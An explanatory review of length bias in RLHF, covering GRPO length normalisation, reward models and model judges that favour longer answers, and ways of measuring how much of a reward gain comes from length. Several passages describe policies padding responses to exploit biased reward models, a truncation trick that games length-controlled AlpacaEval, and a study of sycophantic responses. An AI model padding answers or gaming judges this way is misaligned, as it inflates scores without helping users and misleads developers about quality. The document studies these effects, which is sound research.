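Hugging Face's GRPO trainer now divides by the total number of tokens in the group by default, rather than by each response's own length, so every token counts equally. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this creates a different imbalance. If wrong answers are on average twice as long as right ones, the push away from wrong answers gets twice the weight relative to the push towards right ones. Dr. GRPO has the same imbalance. The paper's method averages over tokens separately for right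 and wrong answers, then combines the two averages, weighted by the number of answers in each set.

They report that counting tokens equally worked better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses varied more in length, and that counting responses equally worked better for Qwen3-1.7B, which had a larger gap between right and wrong answers. The second finding is clearer at the end of training. For the 1.7B model, counting responses equally was ahead by 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points on two training sets. For the 7B model, counting tokens equally was ahead by 1.2 points on one set and behind by 0.8 on the other. The explanation is reasonable, but these margins are small enough that different random seeds might change the results.

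Other researchers disagree about how much the division by length matters:

- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes its effect in GRPO as fairly small, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. The effect is stronger in GSPO, a related method that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.
- *R²PO* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school maths problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left right answers at 212. This is the pattern that Liu and colleagues predicted, but it comes from only 100 test problems.
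- Nohara and colleagues found that dividing by length made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong answers became much longer than right ones. It caused no such trouble on a model that already wrote long reasoning, and whose responses to the same prompt varied less in length.
- In *Clinical-R1* (2025), GRPO sharply shortened the responses of a medical model that had first learned to write long, exhaustive reasoning.

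Even a rule that gives every token equal weight will change response length if right and wrong answers differ in length. A 500-token response contains 499 decisions to continue and one to stop. Rewarding the response makes continuing more likely at each of those 499 points, and penalising it makes continuing less likely. *Cliff* (2026) uses a similar argument to conclude that GRPO lengthens responses only when right answers are longer than wrong ones. That holds if all tokens count equally, but GRPO's original formula does not weight them equally. Under an equal-weight rule, growing length would be some evidence that longer attempts had been succeeding more often.

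### When more tokens help

Length can be a legitimate part of quality. A summary may need another sentence to include the main point, and a proof that skips a step may not help a student. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, sorted pairs of responses into ten kinds of task and labelled each kind by its own criteria. The better response was the longer one in 78% of the summarisation pairs but only 56% of the pairs about extracting information. Labellers can favour length for its own sake, so these figures don't show how much the extra words helped, but they suggest the value of length varies with the task.

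Sometimes a good answer has to be long. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list every object in a crowded image. A response that correctly lists about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a poor one may stop after a tenth of that. Dividing by length would give each token of the poor response about ten times the weight. A fall in average length could also mean that the model was missing objects.

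*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) sorts 16,384 responses to reasoning problems by length and reports an accuracy of 92% for the shortest tenth and 14% for those at the length cap. Difficulty confounds this comparison, because hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Truncation adds to the gap, since a response cut off at the cap may never reach an answer.

*Sample More to Think Less* partly deals with difficulty by grouping problems before comparing lengths. These are its results for a model trained with GRPO:

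| Quarter of responses | Hard problems: average tokens | Accuracy | Very hard problems: average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12,719 | 83.3% | 16,728 | 32.8% |
| Second | 16,292 | 85.4% | 22,026 | 31.3% |
| Third | 19,846 | 64.6% | 25,309 | 25.0% |
| Longest | 23,834 | 60.4% | 27,462 | 17.2% |

Accuracy still falls with length, except between the two shortest quarters of the hard problems. Problems within a group still differ in difficulty, so some confounding probably remains.

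Nohara and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They trained many versions of three small models, using several methods of controlling length at different strengths, and gave every version of a model the same test problems. As average length increased, accuracy often rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, the best length-controlled version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% of answers right with an average of about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no length control got 19.5% with an average of over 12,000. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a similar pattern appeared on other maths and coding tests.

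Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that as responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped improving. Individual answers had become more scattered around the most common one. Extra reasoning might therefore still help a developer who takes a majority vote over many samples, while a user who sees only one answer would be better served by a model that reasons at shorter length.

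On AIME 2025, the hardest of their maths tests, two of the three models were still improving at the longest lengths tried. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. The length at which more tokens stop helping therefore seems to depend on the problem as well as the model, and a single average over easy and hard prompts can be too long for some and too short for others.

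## Why reward models favour long answers

A reward model may score a 300-word explanation two points higher than a 30-word one because the longer answer includes reasons that the shorter one leaves out, or only because it is longer. The second case is length bias. Score and length correlate in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the correlation alone.

### Length as a confound

A small causal diagram separates the two cases. Each arrow means that one thing affects the next:

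useful detail → quality → score

useful detail → length → score

padding → length → score

Useful detail makes an answer both better and longer. A reward model that recognises quality will score such an answer higher, so length and score would correlate even if length itself had no effect on the score. Length bias is the direct effect of length on the score. It makes length a confound, because length correlates with quality and also raises the score, so the score looks like a better guide to quality than it is. Once training starts, a policy can exploit the bias by padding its answers.

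Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew a similar diagram for reward modelling in *Loose lips sink ships*. They suggested that length bias may come from the training data, because annotators tend to favour longer text.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities go together when a third is held fixed. With R for the score, Q for quality and L for length, it is

partial correlation of R and Q = (r_RQ − r_RL × r_QL) / √((1 − r_RL²) × (1 − r_QL²))

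Suppose that, over many responses to one prompt, the correlation is 0.7 between score and length, 0.4 between quality and length, and 0.5 between score and quality. Then

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.4) / √(0.51 × 0.84) = 0.22 / 0.65 = 0.34

Among responses of the same length, the score predicts quality less well than the original correlation of 0.5 suggests. The score accounts for 25% of the variance in quality over all responses but only 11% at a fixed length, as given by the squares of the two correlations.

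These numbers also suggest that the scorer is biased. If length were related to the score only through quality, the correlation between score and length would be about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, well below 0.7.

However, a fall in the correlation is not by itself evidence of bias. Suppose another scorer has no length bias and its correlation with quality is again 0.5, but useful detail matters so much for this prompt that quality and length correlate at 0.8. Score and length then correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the partial correlation is 0.33, almost the same fall as before. Holding length fixed removes most of the differences in quality here, because they come with length, and the scorer's random errors are then larger relative to the differences that remain. The adjustment therefore over-corrects whenever longer answers tend to be better.

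Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look inside the reward model for the effect of length on the score. They find neurons whose activity rises or falls with length or with one of four other surface features, such as bold text. The total effect is the whole change in the score when one response is swapped for another. The controlled direct effect is the change that remains when these neurons are fixed at set values, and it estimates how the responses would compare if they were equal in style. This estimate has the same weakness as the partial correlation, because a neuron that tracks length may also track how detailed a response is.

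Both calculations require somebody to decide which part of length is legitimate, and preference data isn't fully sufficient to decide this. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once the prompt and all the other features are known. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, and some give weight to length where others give it to something that accompanies length, such as detail. More comparisons of the same kind don't remove this ambiguity. Pairs in which the longer response is less detailed would help, but ordinary preference datasets may have few of them.

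### From preference data to scores

In many preference datasets, the longer response wins somewhat more than half the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied how reward models learn from this imbalance. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack has answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and users' upvotes determine which answer counts as better. Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs.
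- RLCD has conversational replies and no human judgements. A language model wrote the preferred reply and the rejected one under different instructions, for example to be unhelpful in the rejected one. They used 40,000 pairs.

They then sampled eight responses to each prompt, computed the correlation between score and length among those eight, and averaged it over the prompts:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
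|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, choosing the longer answer is right only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between reward and length is 0.72. These figures are compatible because a correlation reflects how consistently scores follow length, regardless of the size of the gap between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model based only on which of two answers is longer would do best on WebGPT by scoring the longer one log(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 points higher. This gap is small, but the model would rank every pair by length. A reward model that has learned little else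 can therefore have a weak preference for length and a strong correlation with it. The WebGPT reward model fits this description, since it was only six percentage points more accurate than the rule of choosing the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues also examined which training pairs the reward models learned. They trained the models for several passes through the data and recorded the margin by which the preferred response outscored the rejected one. For most pairs the average margin stayed near zero, so the models barely separated the two responses.

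When the margin between two responses was large, the model had usually scored the longer one higher, whether or not it was the preferred response. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, has a disproportionate effect on training.

They tested this idea by retraining the reward model on about half of the data, keeping the pairs on which the first model was least confident. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three. Easy pairs may explain much of the bias on Stack, but they can't fully explain it on the other two datasets.

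Balancing the data tests more directly whether its imbalance causes the bias. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer and the shorter response won equally often in each group, so that always choosing the longer response would be right half the time.

This removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but its effects on accuracy were very different. The Stack reward model still got 61.9% of pairs right, so it had learned something about quality that did not depend on length. The WebGPT reward model fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it had learned almost nothing apart from length.

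On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the bias can be harder to eliminate than the imbalance in the data suggests, but they do not identify the cause. One possibility is that the reward model learned to reward helpful behaviour, such as offering suggestions, which tends to make new responses longer. Balancing equalises only how often longer responses win, so other differences between long and short responses can remain. If this explanation is right, some of the remaining correlation of 0.62 may not be bias.

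More recent base models show a similar pattern. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on a version of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The preferred response was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs. They measured accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair:

| Base model | Preferred response is longer | Preferred response is shorter |
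|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% | 47.6% |

When the better response was the shorter one, the Gemma reward model picked it slightly less than half the time. Its overall accuracy was still 66.4%, because the better response was the longer one in most pairs.

When Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve to scores and lengths, the score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes declined slightly. Part of the early rise may be justified, since a 20-token reply often omits something the user needs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length and that some users ask for longer answers.

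Reward models may favour long answers even when the preferred responses in their training data are not longer on average. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a reward model on about 80,000 pairs from a Skywork dataset. Including the prompt, the preferred examples averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707. The model's scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. Li and colleagues conclude that the standard training objective itself tends to make reward models learn simple patterns such as length.

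The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A few very long rejected responses could raise the average length of rejected responses even if the longer response won most of the comparisons. The reward model also started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose earlier post-training could have introduced a preference for length. Some of the correlation on RM-Bench may also reflect real differences in quality.

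### Human raters and model judges

People tend to give longer answers higher ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants first said how much they valued attributes such as factuality and helpfulness, then rated up to four responses to each of their own opening prompts. The survey did not ask about length. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and the language of refusals were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures designed to match the attributes in the survey.

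Some of this reflects differences in taste. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings than those who asked for longer ones. The responses were also short, with a median of 57 words, so one more sentence could add a lot. The result is weaker evidence about whether people would prefer 900 words to 600.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual responses, reports that people and model judges both slightly preferred the longer of two responses, people a little more than models. When the responses differed by 40 to 100 words, model judges chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, possibly because some of the longest responses contained gibberish. The comparison did not control for quality, so some of the longer responses chosen may have been better.

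In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 compared answers that the same model had written to the same creative prompt. When the word counts differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The paper notes that this isn't proof of bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

Two later experiments deal with that objection in different ways. *AudioJudge* (2025) uses pairs of spoken responses with tied ratings, so that neither response should be clearly better. All of the audio models it tests as judges favoured the longer one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of text pair. In truncation pairs, the longer response is the more complete one, and all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time. In expansion pairs, where one response is a longer version of the other, the judges disagreed:

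| Judge | Preference for the longer response |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

A positive number means that the judge favoured the longer response. All five models could recognise when length was useful, so a model can value completeness without preferring expanded text. These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

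The effect of length can be large. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has language models rank and score medical answers. It compares each judge's ratings of different answers to the same question, and adjusts for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points in the score on one set of questions, and of 3.00 places and 1.23 points in six-turn conversations. Longer medical answers may well be more complete, so the rise may be partly deserved and partly bias.

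Model judges now supply many of the preferences that developers use to train reward models, so the judges' biases can pass into the scores.

### Correlation across prompts and within them

Researchers often compute the correlation between score and length over all their responses at once. Like the pooled reward SD, this pooled figure mixes differences between prompts with differences within them. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a factual question and two essays:

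| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 40 | 1.1 |
| Factual question | 60 | 0.9 |
| Essay | 400 | 3.1 |
| Essay | 600 | 2.9 |

The pooled correlation between length and reward is 0.93, although the shorter response scores higher on both prompts. Subtracting 2 from both essay scores changes the pooled correlation to −0.23, but the within-prompt correlation stays at −1 and the reward model fits its training comparisons equally well.

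The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for training, because adding the same constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. It is also the one that matters for best-of-n selection, in which a developer samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured both kinds of correlation for five reward models. They sampled 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The average absolute correlation was 0.32 when pooled over prompts and 0.10 within a prompt. Best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure makes the problem look about three times as large as it is there.

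Pooling different kinds of prompt can also hide a relationship between length and ratings. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), model judges rated how sycophantic Gemini models' responses were, meaning how much they flattered or gave in to the user. Across all 1,200 responses, the correlation between length and the sycophancy rating was only 0.18. By prompt category, it reached 0.55 where the user claimed authority and 0.51 where the user proposed something unethical. It was −0.16 where the user wanted praise, because the most sycophantic responses there were short and effusive.

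These correlations are within categories, not single prompts, so they don't control for every difference between prompts. *The Granularity Gap* also can't show whether the judges rewarded length or whether flattery takes more words. The negative correlation in one category is some evidence that the judges weren't responding to length alone.

### Current reward models

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested include an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and four recent ones that were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard test set. The developers of the recent ones had selected their training data to avoid a preference for long responses. The table shows their correlations between score and length:

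| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The recent reward models' within-prompt correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the models that wrote the responses differed. But DeBERTa scored the same responses as the newer models and had the highest correlation in every column, which suggests that newer training data have helped.

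Length can still influence a reward model's choices when the correlation is near zero. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose between right and wrong answers to school maths problems. In one version of the test, the right answers averaged 171 words and the wrong answers 184. In the other, a language model had rewritten the right answers, with instructions to keep the final answers the same, and they averaged 477 words.

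| Reward model | Chose the right answer when it was concise | Chose the right answer when it was verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% mostly reflects a preference for the longer answer. The four recent models instead often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to over-correction in the training data. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes or awkward phrasing that deserved a lower score, but these flaws would have to be severe to make a right answer worse than a wrong one.

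A single correlation can be misleading. The AllenAI model penalised the verbose correct answers more than any other model did, although its pooled correlation of 0.369 would suggest that it favours long responses and its within-prompt correlation of 0.030 on school maths would suggest that it is neutral. Ordinary samples probably vary less in length than the rewritten answers, so they may not show how a reward model treats heavy padding.

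Accuracy on a familiar benchmark can also hide a bias towards long answers. Shinoda and colleagues split the original RewardBench by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter. FsfairX, a reward model from 2024, was 95.1% accurate when the preferred response was longer and 77.9% accurate when it was shorter. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, seemed almost unbiased, with 96.7% and 95.7%. But on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong responses, INF-ORM's accuracy was 92.8% when the better response had the more attractive style and 52.4% when the worse one did. Style includes formatting as well as length, so this gap can't be attributed to length alone.

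Training against length bias doesn't necessarily bring the correlation between reward and length close to zero either. Li and colleagues compared several such methods on RM-Bench, and the lowest correlation was 0.47, against 0.53 for the standard reward model. The 0.47 is not adjusted for quality, so we can't tell from it how much of that correlation a perfect reward model would also show.

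## How much of a gain in reward comes from length

If a reward model favours long responses, a policy can raise its score just by writing more. Researchers have several ways to estimate how much of a gain came about like this, and each one answers a different question:

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Length buckets | How much did the score rise among responses of similar length? |
| Length-only reward | How much of RLHF's gain in win rate remains if the reward depends on nothing but length? |
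| Length-controlled win rate | What would the win rate be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's? |
| Style control | How would voters rank the models if all answers had the same length and formatting? |
| Score-against-length curves | Which training method gets the higher judged score at a given average length? |

Only the first concerns the reward model's own score. The others rely on a judge, who may also favour long responses.

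### Comparing responses of similar length

Singhal and colleagues devised the bucket method in 2023 and applied it to WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, the three datasets on which they had studied length bias in reward models. It has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the SFT model and the trained model, and score them all with the reward model.
2. Sort the responses into buckets by length, each 20 tokens wide.
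3. In each bucket, subtract the SFT model's average score from the trained model's.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of responses in it from both models combined.

The result is the non-length reward gain:

non-length reward gain = Σ (n_b / N) × (trained model's mean score in b − SFT model's mean score in b)

Here n_b is the number of responses in bucket b and N is the number in all buckets. Suppose each model writes 100 responses, and there are only two buckets:

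| | SFT responses | Mean score | Trained model's responses | Mean score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Long | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The average score rises by 0.70. Scores rise by 0.1 within each bucket, and each bucket holds half of the 200 responses, so the non-length reward gain is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, or 14% of the total. The other 0.60 comes from the 60% of responses that moved to the long bucket, where scores are one point higher.

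Singhal and colleagues found these gains for policies trained with PPO:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer responses. This fits the earlier finding that the WebGPT reward model had learned little apart from length. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack. One possible reason is that the SFT model's responses were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more. Another is that answers to technical questions differ in other ways that a reward model can detect.

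The percentages are rough. Singhal and colleagues also list average scores in their comparison of ways to limit length, and these imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10 for the same three settings, instead of 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94. The finding is specific to training for helpfulness. When they trained a reward model on harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, possibly because refusals are short and usually harmless, and PPO did not make the responses longer.

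### When the buckets mislead

The method can only compare the models at lengths where both produced responses. Singhal and colleagues warn that the two models' response lengths overlapped little on WebGPT and Stack. The 2% figure for WebGPT therefore depends heavily on the SFT model's longest responses and the PPO model's shortest ones, and neither group is typical of its model.

To get more overlap, they repeated the experiment with three times the KL coefficient, which held the average WebGPT response to 120 tokens. The non-length share of the gain rose to 15%, but the total gain was only 0.20. The WebGPT share therefore depends on the KL coefficient, although length accounts for most of the gain at both settings. The non-length share was 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

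The weights also matter when the gain differs between buckets, and no choice of weights is clearly right. Suppose that in the example above the trained model's long responses score 1.5 and its short ones still score 0, so the total gain is 1.0. The non-length share is then 25% with the combined weights, 10% with weights from the SFT model's responses, and 40% with weights from the trained model's.

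A more basic problem is that training itself changes which responses are long. An SFT model may write at length only when the prompt calls for it, while a trained model may do so for every prompt. The long bucket then compares answers to different questions. Here is an extreme case:

| | SFT model | Score | Trained model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple prompts | short | 0 | long | 1 |
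| 50 complex prompts | long | 2 | long | 3 |

Every score rises by one point. Length doesn't change on the complex prompts, so at least half of the total gain has nothing to do with length. But the non-length reward gain is zero, because only the long bucket has responses from both models, and there the SFT model averages 2 and the trained model averages (1 + 3) / 2 = 2.

This error could also go the other way, since the offsets between prompts are arbitrary. If the reward model scored responses to simple prompts higher than responses to complex ones, the method would overstate the non-length gain. Comparing similarly long responses to the same prompt would solve this, but it would take many samples per prompt and would fail where the two models' response lengths don't overlap.

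Even a perfect estimate would count the value of any useful detail in longer answers as a length effect, so a non-length share of 2% doesn't mean that 98% of the gain in reward came from padding.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also approached the question from the opposite direction. They discarded the reward model and ran PPO with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens:

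reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For WebGPT, a response of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, and responses of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. The usual KL penalty still applies.

They then compared the resulting policies with the SFT model on 500 new prompts per dataset. The judge was AlpacaFarm, a panel of twelve simulated annotators that ran on OpenAI's models of the time. As a control, they also sampled eight responses to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each win rate against the SFT model, with the mean length in brackets:

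| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the small gaps between the two are not meaningful.

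The longest-of-eight control tests whether the judge simply preferred longer text. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest SFT responses were longer than those of the length-only policy but did no better than an ordinary SFT response, so the length-only policy had learned something besides length on those two datasets. On Stack, picking the longest response worked almost as well as training did, so a preference for length could explain nearly the whole gain.

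The control isn't perfect, because the longest of eight samples may be the one that rambled or repeated itself. A judge could like well-written long answers and still reject a sample like that.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led the policy to lengthen its responses with description rather than repetitive filler, which would be improbable under the reference model. The results for WebGPT and RLCD support this, since without the penalty the responses grew longer and the win rate fell to almost 50%.

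The experiment reflects badly on the reward models of 2023, since policies trained with rewards learned from thousands of human or synthetic preferences did no better than one trained with a one-line formula. It doesn't show that RLHF can only make answers longer. On WebGPT, the length-only policy got nearly the same win rate as ordinary PPO with about half the tokens, so most of the length PPO added there did little to raise the win rate, even though the judge may have preferred longer answers.

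### Later tests of the length-only result

All of these policies were 7-billion-parameter Llama models from 2023, and Singhal and colleagues mostly trained them for 150 to 200 steps. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a Llama 2 model of the same size for up to 5,000 steps. Their length reward was the number of words divided by 100, with no target length, so longer responses always earned more. They used a strong reward model, StarlingRM-34B, as a stand-in for quality.

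The StarlingRM score rose over the first 1,000 steps and then fell, while the length reward kept going up. Kim and Seo conclude that rewarding length works only for the first few steps. That is plausible, but they also removed the target, which would have penalised responses for growing too long, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

They tried adding other simple features to the reward, and compared the results on the AlpacaEval prompts:

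| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Mean tokens | Share of sentences on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 15.9% | 126 | 85.9% |
| Length | 16.9% | 351 | 76.5% |
| Length × lack of repetition | 20.3% | 285 | 81.6% |
| Length × lack of repetition × relevance to the prompt | 23.2% | 305 | 84.8% |
| UltraRM-13B | 28.0% | 213 | 83.1% |
| StarlingRM-34B | 29.1% | 220 | 85.3% |

A policy trained to maximize length alone gained one point in win rate, while one trained with UltraRM, a learned reward model, gained twelve. Nearly a third of the four-word phrases in the length-only policy's responses were repeats. The same policy did much better on another benchmark, Vicuna-Bench, where its win rate was 67.5%, compared with 73.8% for the UltraRM policy and 50% for the SFT model. How much of RLHF's benefit length can reproduce therefore depends a good deal on the judge and the prompts.

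A slightly less crude rule, which multiplied length by lack of repetition, did well on a second training set, AlpacaFarm. The policy trained with it had a win rate of 41.6%, compared with 34.1% for UltraRM and 44.0% for StarlingRM. But its score on a collection of other language tasks fell from 34.9 to 13.1, so the rule had made it worse at following ordinary instructions. StarlingRM caused a similar fall, to 17.3.

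Newer models give clearer evidence that judged quality can rise without extra length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user prompts with a model as judge. Standard GRPO doubled the average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of GRPO with a length control raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average response grew by only 7 tokens, to 1,178. A longer average can't explain that gain, though the policy could still have learned to raise the judge's scores in other ways, such as formatting.

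In models that reason before they answer, responses can also grow without the final answer getting much longer. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), responses grew rapidly during RLHF, but mostly in the reasoning, which wasn't part of the judge's input, so the length of the reasoning can't itself have raised the judge's scores. For such models, the bucket method should sort responses by the length of the final answer.

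None of this work directly repeats the 2023 experiment on a large current model. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, a 2026 paper on models that take images as input, still treats Singhal and colleagues' study as the cleanest precedent and notes that all the evidence comes from chat models.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A version of GPT-4 Turbo also judges the responses. Developers soon learned that verbose models did well on the benchmark, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's.

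They fit a regression to the judge's preferences. Its prediction for model m, baseline b and instruction x is

P(m wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ × tanh((length_m − length_b) / SD of the length differences)

instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry formula does with a difference in scores. The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, φ is the weight of length in the judge's choices, and the tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x.

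To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. For a response one SD longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76, so the sum is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81 and the predicted win rate is 69%. With the length term set to zero, it is 55%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction, and its length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. We'd expect a sound measure to change somewhat, because a very concise answer may leave out something useful.

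They also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the improvement was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). The higher correlation is evidence that length control brings the model judge closer to human voters, but not necessarily that it isolates quality, because those voters may favour long answers too.

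The regression did better than two simpler corrections:

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation when told to be concise or verbose | Win-rate gain from a truncation trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Averaged over longer and shorter responses | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

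The last method is a form of bucketing, with one bucket for prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for prompts where it wrote less. The truncation trick exploits small buckets by cutting nearly all of a model's responses to a few characters and leaving a few good ones at normal length, so that those few determine half of the result.

The trick can also bias the regression, because it makes shortness look like the cause of every loss. It raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced that win rate to 12.2% by adding a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes wins and losses to length only when the model doesn't explain them.

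### When a length-controlled result is unreliable

Regression, like bucketing, needs overlap in length, but it gives an answer even when there is none. Suppose a model's responses are always at least three SDs longer than the baseline's. The tanh is then almost exactly 1 for every instruction, so the data determine only the sum of the model term and φ. A model term of 0.2 with φ = 0.6 and a model term of 0.8 with φ = 0 both predict a win rate of 69%, but after length control the first gives 55% and the second 69%. The penalty on φ favours the second, so a model that is always verbose may get too much credit.

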